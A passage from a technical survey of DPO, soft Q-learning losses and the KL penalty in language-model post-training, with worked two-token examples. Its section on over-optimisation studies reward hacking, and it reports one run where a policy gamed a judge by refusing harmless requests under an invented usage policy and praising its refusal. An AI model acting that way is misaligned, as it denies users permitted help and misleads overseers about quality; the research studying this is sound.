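Inserting this formula into the Bradley–Terry model makes V(x) cancel as well, because both responses start from the same prompt:

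P(y ≻ y′) = σ(β W(y) − β W(y′))

DPO computes W with the model in training and maximises the probability of the labellers' choices:

L_DPO(π) = −E_D log σ(β W(y_w) − β W(y_l))

The loss needs no reward model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that learning the true preference probabilities is equivalent to learning π* under the Bradley–Terry model.

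If a conversation includes random replies from a user or a tool, path consistency holds only on average, and a labeller may prefer one conversation over another partly because of a lucky reply.

### One comparison in the two-token example

Suppose a labeller compares *aa* with *ba*, with β = 1 and the rewards from the earlier table. The true probability of choosing *aa* is σ(ln 6 − ln 2) = 3/4. Before training, all log-ratios are zero, so the model's probability is 1/2 and the loss for this choice is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Under the optimal policy, W is 0.693 for *aa* and −0.405 for *ba*. The difference is ln 3, so the model's probability is 3/4 and the loss is 0.288.

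Unlike the Bellman losses, DPO's loss stays above zero at the optimum, because labellers' choices are random. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks *ba* a quarter of the time, and the optimal policy's loss on those labels is 1.386. Averaged over both choices, its loss is 0.562, the lowest any policy can achieve on such labels.

One gradient step on this pair shows how DPO distributes credit among tokens. With a separate parameter for each logit and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of *a* as the first token rises from 0.5 to 0.525. The probability of *a* after a first *a* rises to 0.512, and the probability of *a* after a first *b* falls to 0.488. The last change is in the wrong direction, since the optimal probability is 2/3. It happens because DPO raises the probability of every token in the preferred response and lowers the probability of every token in the other.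 Learning that *a* is the better second token after *b* requires a comparison between *ba* and *bb*.

### Squared losses on reward differences

A developer who has scores for both responses can train on the difference between them, which contains more information than the choice alone. The loss is the squared difference of two whole-response Bellman residuals, from which the prompt's value has cancelled:

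[ΔR − β ΔW]²

Here ΔR = R(x, y) − R(x, y′) and ΔW = W(y) − W(y′). For *aa* and *ba*, this loss starts at (ln 3)² ≈ 1.207 and reaches zero at the optimum.

Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), the method of Flet-Berliac and colleagues, uses this loss. They first write it as a quantity to maximise, which at first sight has little to do with Bellman residuals:

(ΔR − (β/2) ΔW) ΔW = [ΔR² − (ΔR − β ΔW)²]/(2β)

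The term ΔR² does not depend on the model, so maximising the left-hand side minimises the squared difference of residuals. Their Theorem 1 states that π* is the only optimum if the reference model and the distributions that supply the two responses all have the same support.

CoPG's gradient has the form of a policy gradient whose baseline is the average of R − βW over the data. When the current model generates both responses, the expected gradient is twice the ordinary policy gradient. When the data come from another source, this particular baseline is essential. Flet-Berliac and colleagues demonstrated this with a choice among three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, using β = 0.5 and a dataset of 10,000 pairs that consisted mostly of the worst option. CoPG converged to the optimal policy. An ordinary policy gradient made the initial policy worse when it had no baseline, and settled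 on a wrong policy when its baseline was the current policy's expected reward.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarise Reddit posts. They treated the reward model as the true reward and used it to rank the responses for DPO. They also tested identity preference optimisation (IPO), which minimises [1/2 − β ΔW]², the CoPG loss with every reward difference set to 1/2. Each method used its best β from a sweep of six values. On 1,024 validation prompts, CoPG achieved the highest reward, followed by IPO and then DPO.

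They attribute DPO's result to the information lost when two scores become one ranking. They also say the rankings followed the Bradley–Terry model, but this seems wrong because the higher-scoring response always won, whereas Bradley–Terry labellers sometimes pick the response with the lower reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using scores where they exist, but it did not test DPO on the kind of data its derivation assumes.

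*REBEL* (2024) also regresses on reward differences to eliminate the normalising sum Z(x). In each round, the latest model serves as the reference and generates at least one response in each pair. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), when the latest model generates both responses, the only difference from online DPO with a squared loss on observed rewards is that online DPO keeps the original reference model.

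Pairing does not always help when scores are available. Lee and colleagues analyse reward learning in which each score is the sum of a part the model can represent and an arbitrary offset for the prompt. Fitting the scores directly forces the model to account for the offset, which can distort its estimates. Fitting differences removes the offset, but the difference between two independently noisy scores has twice the noise variance of one score. For a finite set of candidate functions, their error bound for differences has no offset term. For linear models, neither method is always better. Among the earlier experiments they review, pairwise training improved mathematical reasoning in one, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari games. Their theory covers reward models, but much the same tradeoff applies to a language model trained on V̂(x) + βW(y), with V(x) as the offset.

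### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Many different token rewards produce the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if some function Φ of the state satisfies

r′(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

This is potential-based shaping, which ShiQ uses to correct its initial logits. If Φ is zero at the end of every response, shaping leaves both the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged.

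The two-token example has at least three natural reward functions in one such class. The first gives all the reward at the end. The second gives ln 3 for an *a* in the first position and ln 2 for an *a* in the second position. The third is β times the log-ratio under the optimal policy.

| Token or total | Reward at the end | Separate token rewards | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of aa | 0 | 1.099 | 0.405 |
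| Second token of aa | 1.792 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| Total for aa | 1.792 | 1.792 | 0.693 |
| First token of ba | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Second token of ba | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| Total for ba | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.405 |
| aa minus ba | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

No set of comparisons between complete responses can show which column the labellers had in mind.

Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues states that every reward class consistent with the Bradley–Terry model contains a reward of the form β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. In the proof, this reward equals r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) for the optimal policy, which is r shaped with the potential Φ = V. DPO can therefore represent the optimal policy for any token-level reward, but its training data compare only whole responses, and whether it finds that policy depends on those data.

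They also prove that each reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function and vice versa, because text generation never returns to an earlier state. They conclude that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. This is true even of an untrained network, so we learn little from it about any particular model. They acknowledge that the reward can be erratic. Only training connects it to human preferences.

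DPO does not learn the prompt's value, V(x). Of all the rewards in its equivalence class, the log-ratio reward is the one for which every soft value is zero. Adding a constant to all the logits at a position also leaves the loss unchanged, so the log-partition of a model trained with DPO does not estimate how well the model will do on a prompt. The sum of the log-ratios can still rank partial responses to the same prompt, because the missing V(x) is the same for all of them.

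### Does DPO credit the right tokens?

Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers changed a correct summary of the post to mention a 250k offer and a management position, then coloured each token by β times its log-ratio. Both errors stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. In two other summaries, a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone" also stood out.

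These examples show that a loss on whole responses can produce informative token values. But they are only a few cases with obvious errors, and Rafailov and colleagues called for larger studies.

Later results are less favourable. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plotted the same quantity for a pair of responses and found nearly uniform values. DPO gave lower values to several wrong tokens in the losing response but missed subtler differences between the responses. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, the average difference in βW between winner and loser was 0.54 for DPO and 0.74 for a modified version, DPO-BMC. A larger difference does not prove better credit assignment, because moving further from the reference model can also increase it.

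Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token values through a DPO training run. The tokens with the largest values early in training only partly overlapped with those at the end, and the ranking settled gradually. They cite a 2025 finding that DPO's token values can give too much weight to punctuation and line breaks, and suggest that this reflects an early stage of training. They also found that token values fluctuated more between checkpoints at positions where the reference model was uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86, so a large log-ratio can reflect noise as well as importance.

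Se-DPO multiplies each log-ratio by a weight that a small network computes from the size of the log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty. Llama 3 8B, trained with Se-DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model, had a win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following. The win rate was 40.8% with DPO and only 41.2% with fixed weights. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, Se-DPO scored lower than DPO (6.9 against 8.2).

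Such weights also weaken the link to the soft Bellman equation. If β varies only with the state, the derivation of DPO still works and the intermediate values still cancel. Se-DPO's weights depend on the chosen token and on the rest of the response, so this argument does not apply. Zhao and colleagues describe their loss as an approximation.

Labels for parts of a response can supply information that comparisons of whole responses lack. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to score each sentence on five aspects, such as correctness and clarity, and weighted the log-ratios by these scores. The gains over DPO were small. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the win rate rose from 29.4% to 30.3% for one model and from 25.9% to 27.0% for another, with margins of error of about two points.

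### Search with a model trained by DPO

Search methods for text often use a separate value network to decide which partial responses to extend. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal policy's own probabilities can do this job. After K tokens, the rewards so far, the reference terms and the value of the state reached add up to

Σ_{t≤K} [r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V(s_{K+1}) = V(x) + β Σ_{t≤K} log π*(a_t|s_t)

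V(x) is the same for all continuations, so the best partial response by this measure is the most probable one under π*. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at each step, is therefore an approximate search for reward.

The test used 256 held-out Reddit posts and models trained with three values of β. GPT-4 compared each generated summary with the one that labellers had preferred in the dataset. Keeping five partial responses improved win rates by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

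Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which a stronger search exploits errors in the learned reward. This explanation fits their theory, but beam search can also help or harm a model without preference training. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the gain came from DPO.

### Why the preferred response can become less probable

One might expect DPO to raise the probability of preferred responses and lower that of rejected ones. In practice, both often fall, with the rejected responses falling faster. Rafailov and colleagues explain part of this with an identity. Averaged over responses from the reference model,

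E[β W(y)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side of the identity is zero at the start and negative once the policy has changed, so the average log-ratio must fall. Developers often produce the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. If the reference model matches the distribution of those responses, the identity averages over them, and their average log-probability under the policy must also fall.

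Their experiment is consistent with this account. When they fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred summaries before DPO, the average log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the log-ratios showed no clear trend, and the average for preferred summaries stayed above zero.

The optimal policy can lower the probability of an individual response, even a preferred one. At the optimum, β W(y) = R(x, y) − V(x), so a response becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds the soft value of the prompt. In the two-token example, labellers prefer *ba* to *bb* two times in three, but the optimal policy lowers the probability of *ba* from 25% to 16.7% because *aa* is much better than either.

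But a fall in the preferred response's probability can also mean that probability is moving to responses that nobody has compared. Like the squared pairwise loss, DPO's loss constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so fitting a preference can lower the probability of both. This can happen even in a model with one adjustable number, θ, and three responses that each start with a probability of 1/3. The model adds θ to the preferred response's logit, 2θ to the rejected one's and nothing to that of the third, which is not in the data. The preferred response is more likely than the rejected one only when θ is negative. At θ = −1, the preferred response has a probability of 24%, the rejected one 9% and the third 67%. A large network has far more freedom, but a single gradient step can have a similar effect when the two compared responses share much of their wording.

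Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO may lower the probability of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses. Raheja and Pochhi call this likelihood displacement and likewise attribute it to the limitations of fixed datasets. They add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training.

Fresh comparisons address this cause directly. If the third response in the example became common, the model would soon generate it and a labeller would judge it. Kim and colleagues analyse a version of DPO that generates new pairs with the current model in each round. For a simple class of policies and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds once the batches are large enough. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε then grows only as log(1/ε), whereas for any method limited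 to pairs from the initial model it grows as 1/ε² in the worst case. Fresh pairs also gave better results in their experiments with language models. The theory supports this remedy by showing how quickly the policy approaches π*, but it doesn't measure how much of the observed fall comes from missing comparisons.

### When preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry

The derivation of DPO assumes that labellers sometimes choose the worse response, and that how often they do so depends on the size of the reward difference. If labellers always prefer *aa* to *ba*, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between their log-ratios grows. The loss is 0.288 at the correct gap of ln 3, but only 0.007 at a gap of 5. Unlimited training would drive the probability of *ba* to zero, although its probability under π* is 1/6, and no choice of β would prevent this.

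Clavier and colleagues simulated this case with the same three options that Flet-Berliac and colleagues had used, but with labels that always favoured the option with the higher reward. DPO converged to a biased policy. Real datasets are similar in that a pair usually has only one label. A single label doesn't show whether the choice was close, so the model has to infer this from similar pairs.

IPO's fixed target stops the gap from growing without limit, but the target does not depend on how much better one response is than another. Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested IPO on the three options with labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and it converged to a biased policy. IPO's own objective is based on how often a response wins, so this bias is relative to the reward-based optimum.

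Preferences can also form cycles, which Raheja and Pochhi say happens when different qualities dominate different comparisons. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. To fit these preferences, the Bradley–Terry model would need a reward difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 at every step, but the three differences must add up to zero. If each pair is equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, and DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged even though every comparison shows a strong preference. One alternative, Nash learning, drops the reward and searches for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against any other policy's.

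Disagreement between labellers causes a less visible error. If 60% of labellers always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the pooled data look the same as if every labeller chose A 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 in both cases. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model, the policy produces A about 58 times as often as B, although 40% of labellers prefer B. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise comparisons. A reward model trained on the same pairs has the same error, which carries over to any Bellman loss that uses its scores.

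## What does the KL regularisation term do?

The usual reason for the KL penalty is to keep the trained model close to the reference model. Soft Q-learning depends on it for other reasons too. The penalty makes the Bellman equation smooth, lets one network represent both the policy and the values, and makes path consistency hold for every response, good or bad. (The temporal-difference penalty that some methods add to maximum likelihood is a different regulariser.)

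### What disappears when β reaches zero

Without the penalty, the value of a state is the largest Q-value among the possible next tokens. The gradient of this maximum reaches only the best token, and it switches abruptly when another token becomes the best. With the penalty, the value is a log-sum-exp whose derivative with respect to Q(s, a) is π*(a|s), so every token contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability under the optimal policy. When β is small, this soft value stays close to the maximum. If a is the best token, the soft value is at most β log [1/π_ref(a|s)] below the maximum, which is 0.009 for a reference probability of 1% and β = 0.002.

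With a positive β, the optimal policy's log-ratios give each token's soft advantage. Without a penalty, the best policy in the two-token example always writes aa, so its probabilities don't show whether ab is better than bb. The logits also have no finite limit as β approaches zero, because training adds Q/β to each reference logit, and halving β roughly doubles that term.

Path consistency also fails without the KL term, because it needs the log-ratios to offset the lower reward of poor choices. Setting β = 0 removes them from a whole-response loss and leaves [V̂(x) − R(x, y)]². With equal numbers of the four two-token responses, this loss is smallest when V̂(x) is 0.896, the average reward, although the best policy's reward is 1.792. The loss also has no gradient with respect to the policy.

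For positive β, the optimal policies in the example are as follows.

| β | aa | ab | ba | bb | Mean reward | KL from reference | Soft value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.54 | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.29 | 0.19 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the mean reward by 0.26 and triples the KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues point out that as β grows from zero, the soft value falls from the highest reward (here 1.792) towards the reference model's average reward (here 0.896).

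### Entropy bonuses

As Schulman and colleagues noted, an entropy bonus is equivalent to the KL penalty with a uniform reference, because for K options

KL(π ‖ uniform) = log K − H(π)

The KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus if β log π_ref(a|s) is counted as part of the reward, as Yuan and colleagues do. An entropy bonus alone would make the Bellman equation smooth and keep path consistency, but the preference for readable text comes from the π_ref term.

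When responses vary in length, a KL penalty towards a uniform reference differs from an entropy bonus by more than a constant, because it also subtracts β log K at every token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and β = 0.002, this is 0.024 per token, or about 24 for a response of 1,000 tokens. Under the entropy bonus alone, a model can get a bonus of up to this amount by writing random tokens. If the task reward is at most 1, long random strings dominate the optimal policy. The two-token example avoids this problem because all its responses have the same length.

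### A tiny penalty is different from none

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to the responses with the highest reward. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one correct method 6% of the time, by another 4% of the time, and otherwise fails. With a very small β, the optimal policy uses the two methods 60% and 40% of the time. With β = 0, every split between them earns the same reward, so the result depends on how training proceeds.

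Training tends to favour the more common of several successful methods, because a policy gradient raises a successful option's logit in proportion to its current probability. Options that start out more probable therefore gain more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that, without the KL term, the policy collapses to the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. Its theory therefore assumes a KL coefficient β that shrinks towards zero but stays positive. Cohen and colleagues also value a small β because, in theory, it preserves the full variety of the reference model's correct answers.

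### Values of β in published runs

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) writes the objective with a reward scale a and a penalty weight λ. Only their ratio β = λ/a affects the optimum, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

| Run | Reward | β or KL weight |
|---|---|---|
| SPO, programming | 0 or −1 | 0.087 (about 1/11.5) |
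| ShiQ, UltraFeedback | learned score | 0.0075 to 0.03 worked best |
| TBRM, mathematics | 1 if correct | 0.002 |
| PPO and GRPO baselines for TBRM | 1 if correct | 0.001 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient method without a value network. It samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its KL weight therefore balances the KL penalty against standardised rewards, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others.

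SPO and TBRM both have rewards that differ by 1 between success and failure, so their values of β are directly comparable. If the reference model succeeds with probability q, the optimal policy succeeds with probability

q exp(1/β) / [q exp(1/β) + 1 − q]

In SPO, exp(1/β) is 100,000. The optimal policy solves a problem 99% of the time if the reference model solves it once in a thousand attempts, but only 9% of the time if the reference model solves it once in a million. In TBRM, exp(1/β) is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, so the optimal policy solves practically every problem that the reference model could solve by chance.

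The best β depends on the loss. On UltraFeedback, Clavier and colleagues tried eleven values for ShiQ, from 0.001 to 0.1, and found the best results in the lower middle of that range. CoPG and DPO did better with larger values, so the researchers searched up to 0.3 for those two. ShiQ and CoPG have the same optimal policy for a given β, so the same β should have suited both if both had reached that policy, but in practice β also changes how training proceeds.

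### Training with a reward of 500

TBRM divides the reward by β, so the reward for a correct answer is 500 in logit units. The loss for the first correct answer is then about 500², or 250,000. For a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, the log-partition at the prompt must reach about 498 at the optimum, and the total log-ratio of a wrong answer must fall to about −498.

The training details in Yuan and colleagues' appendix include no special treatment of this scale. They list a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for most TBRM runs (2 × 10⁻⁶ for one), compared with 10⁻⁶ for PPO's policy, and the same number of steps for every method.

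A likely explanation is that TBRM trained on fresh responses, where a wrong value for the prompt does not bias the policy's update. The expected gradient through the log-probabilities is then

−(2/β) ∇J(π)

This has the same direction as an ordinary policy-gradient step, and the factor 2/β changes only its size. Optimisers such as Adam largely remove a constant factor because they divide each gradient by a running estimate of its magnitude. The policy can therefore improve long before any log-partition approaches 498. This argument does not apply to old responses, so these runs provide little evidence that β = 0.002 would work off-policy.

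The guarantee for TBRM also accounts for this scale by multiplying the remaining loss by β², which converts it back into squared units of reward. With β = 0.002, an average squared residual of 2,500 corresponds to a typical reward error of only 0.1. The theorem also assumes that all logits stay below C/β for some constant C of at least 1, so the limit at this β is at least 500.

### Does the penalty prevent exploitation of reward errors?

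When a language model is trained on human feedback, the KL penalty is mainly meant to limit how much the model exploits errors in the learned reward, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

At the optimum, β determines how large a reward error the KL term can protect against. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of bad response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it δ higher than everything else. The optimal policy multiplies its odds by exp(δ/β), so it becomes the most common kind of response once δ exceeds β ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8β. With SPO's β, δ would have to exceed 1.2, which is more than the full range of a 0-to-1 reward, but with TBRM's β it would only have to exceed 0.028.

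TBRM's reward comes from checking the final answer, so it does not have small scoring errors of this kind. An incorrect response that passes the check gets the same reward as a correct one. The optimal policy therefore produces the two in the same ratio as the reference model, although training may not reach that optimum.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for some reward errors no KL penalty is strong enough. They treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and their result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policy can achieve any average reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

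The construction makes very high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that its average is 1.5. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% lifts the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 lifts the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, lifting the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

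If the extreme rewards come from errors, the new policy is no better than the reference model, because nearly all its responses are the same as before. Soft Q-learning would also have no optimal policy here, because a heavy tail by definition makes the average of exp(R/β) infinite for every β, which makes the soft value infinite. Real responses have a maximum length, which makes every reward finite, but a few extreme responses could still dominate the soft value.

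The theory is more favourable when errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues show that the optimal policy's average quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution and the reward has errors only for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1. Selecting for higher rewards then favours middling responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0. The correct limit is 1, but quality stops improving in either case.

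Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for text from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, though some results for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it cannot rule out worse errors. Still, heavy tails probably do not explain most observed over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are dependent.

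Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a larger model whose scores they treated as the truth. They then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the imitator's scores as the reward. Without a penalty, the imitator's scores kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores began to fall. The Llama model exploited the imitator similarly with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Liu and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues (2023) found that the penalty did not measurably improve the true score.

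GRPO standardises rewards, so even the largest of these weights subtracts only a tenth of a standard deviation per unit of KL divergence. A large enough weight would prevent exploitation by stopping the model from changing at all. None of the tested weights prevented exploitation while still allowing useful learning, but the experiment did not test weights above 0.1. The large model is also an imperfect standard. In other runs, without a KL penalty, a policy earned high scores from it by refusing harmless requests, citing an invented usage policy and praising its own refusal.

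In the conclusion of ShiQ, Clavier and colleagues acknowledge the problem of reward hacking and expect the KL penalty to help against it. But their method assumes a reliable reward model, which they say is rare in practice, and the KL penalty is its only protection where a learned reward is wrong.

One alternative is to add a second source of information about quality. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) combines a loss on rewards with a loss on preference pairs, and reports less reward hacking in safety training with a learned reward model. The preference pairs can contradict the reward model where it is wrong, whereas the KL penalty discourages departures from the reference model whether or not they improve quality.

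### Reasoning recipes without the penalty

Several recipes for training reasoning models dropped the KL term in 2025. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the developers of these recipes argued that a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning. Checking answers automatically also removes much of the need to guard against a faulty reward model. Without the KL term, a policy-gradient method no longer needs to keep the reference model in memory.

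The KL penalty often has little measured effect on accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. The model trained without the penalty scored higher on four of the five sets, mostly by a point or less. Liu and colleagues trained without a penalty by default because they saw no benefit from one.

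Longer training and broader tests favour keeping the KL penalty. *APO* (2025) trained a model that handles both images and text. Without the penalty, the model's reasoning improved faster and was ahead for most of the run, but later declined. With the penalty, its reasoning improved more slowly but kept improving, and it did better on general tests throughout. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting. *Scaling Up RL* kept the penalty in a long training run because it made training more stable and kept outputs varied.

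A developer can set the KL weight β to zero in a policy gradient method, but not in a Bellman loss. In TBRM, the term R/β would be infinite. In ShiQ, every term that depends on the model is multiplied by β, so the loss would be constant and the model would stop training. The closest equivalent is a very small β, as in TBRM. Replacing the reference with a uniform distribution would keep the equations valid but bring back the problem of long random strings.

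### Moving the reference model

A compromise is to keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* resets the reference because the KL term can come to dominate the loss, which makes the updates progressively smaller. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the reference with the current model at regular intervals. Its reward favours short reasoning, and a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Updating the reference limits each change while allowing a large total change.

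The effect on the optimum is easy to calculate. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, the optimal policy of each round becomes the reference for the next, with the same β. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(R/β), so after m rounds

π_m(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(m R(x, y)/β)

This is the optimal policy for the original reference model with β/m in place of β. In the two-token example, two rounds with β = 2 give the policy for β = 1, and four rounds give the policy for β = 0.5. Real training rarely reaches the optimum in each round, so the effective β falls more slowly. A moving reference therefore controls how fast the policy changes, but protects less against reward errors with every reset.

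Resetting the reference model also affects the values learned with a Bellman loss. After the first round with β = 2, the example prompt's soft value is 1.00. The better reference model raises the correct value for the second round to 1.20. ShiQ measures the value relative to the reference model's log-partition, so the reset returns its estimate to zero, whereas TBRM's estimate stays at 1.00. ShiQ could keep its estimate by continuing to subtract the original model's log-partition, but this would require a third model in memory.

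SPO has a different difficulty, because its sampled value estimates apply to only one reference model. Cohen and colleagues therefore left the reference model unchanged. They expect that updating it would improve their results, and report that preliminary experiments using the old estimates support this.

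## How does the objective relate to cross-entropy over trajectories?

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a cross-entropy, and reinforcement learning maximises J. Both can train a model towards the same policy, π*. As the proof of the formula for π* showed, the objective for a single prompt is

J(π) = V(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

A policy's J is therefore below the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. In the two-token example, J is 0.896 for the reference model and 1.099 for π*. The difference, 0.203, is KL(π_ref ‖ π*).

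*A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (Richemond, 2017) also relates a policy's shortfall to its KL divergence from the optimal policy, through an inequality. Its equivalence proof is rigorous for an agent that makes a single choice but heuristic for longer sequences. The single-choice case covers language models if we treat a whole response as one action.

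Cross-entropy training towards π* minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), rather than the reverse, KL(π ‖ π*). The cross-entropies in DPO and SPO are different quantities, since DPO's concerns which of two responses a labeller prefers and SPO's concerns whether a response succeeds.

### Forward and reverse divergence

Nobody can sample from π* directly, but we can rewrite its cross-entropy as an average over responses from the reference model:

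H(π*, π_θ) = E_{y∼π_ref} [ (exp(R(x, y)/β)/Z(x)) · (−log π_θ(y|x)) ]

This is supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own responses, each weighted by exp(R/β)/Z(x). In the two-token example, the weights are 2 for *aa*, 1 for *ab*, 2/3 for *ba* and 1/3 for *bb*.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, β is small, and the reference model answers correctly with probability q. Correct responses then get a weight of about 1/q and wrong ones get a weight near zero, so the method amounts to fine-tuning on correct answers alone. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, object to such filtering because low-reward trajectories also contain useful information.

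Minimizing the divergence in either direction gives π* if the model can represent it. A more limited model can only approximate π*, and the approximation depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose that β = 1, that *aa* and *bb* each have reward ln 99 ≈ 4.6, that *ab* and *ba* have reward 0, and that the model must choose its second token without conditioning on the first.

| Policy | aa | bb | ab or ba | Mean reward |
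|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 4.55 |
| Best by cross-entropy from π* | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2.30 |
| Best by J | 97.8% | 0.01% | 2.2% | 4.49 |

Cross-entropy becomes very large if the model rarely produces a response that π* often produces, so minimising it makes the model cover both good responses, even though half its output is then worthless. J penalises responses that π* rarely produces, so optimising J makes the model converge to one good response and almost never produce the other. The model could equally well converge to *bb*. Real language models condition on their earlier tokens, so the conflict is milder, but a network that cannot represent π* exactly still has a similar tradeoff between coverage and quality.

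### The trajectory residual as a signed weight

TBRM, ReVal and the other whole-response losses square a residual. If we supply the exact prompt value and divide by β, the residual is

δ(y) = V(x)/β + log [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − R(x, y)/β

The formula for the optimal policy gives log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + R(x, y)/β − V(x)/β. Substituting this leaves

δ(y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π*(y|x)

The residual δ(y) is the amount by which the model's log-probability for a response exceeds that response's log-probability under the optimal policy. The gradient of ½δ² is δ(y) ∇log π_θ(y|x), while the cross-entropy gradient for the same response is −∇log π_θ(y|x). A gradient step on the squared residual is therefore a cross-entropy step weighted by log π*(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x). The weight is positive when the model's probability for the response is too low and negative when it is too high.

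The negative weights matter when another policy μ produced the data. Plain cross-entropy would train the model to imitate μ regardless of the rewards. Cross-entropy from π* would require weighting each response by π*(y|x)/μ(y|x), which requires knowing its probability under μ. The signed weight does not depend on μ, and it is zero for every response when the model matches π*.

The two kinds of weight are similar when the current model equals the reference model. When the current model generates the data, we can subtract 1 from every cross-entropy weight without changing the expected gradient. The last column below shows the weights after this subtraction.

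| Response | Signed weight, log (π*/π_ref) | Cross-entropy weight minus 1, π*/π_ref − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.693 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0 |
| ba | −0.405 | −0.333 |
| bb | −1.099 | −0.667 |

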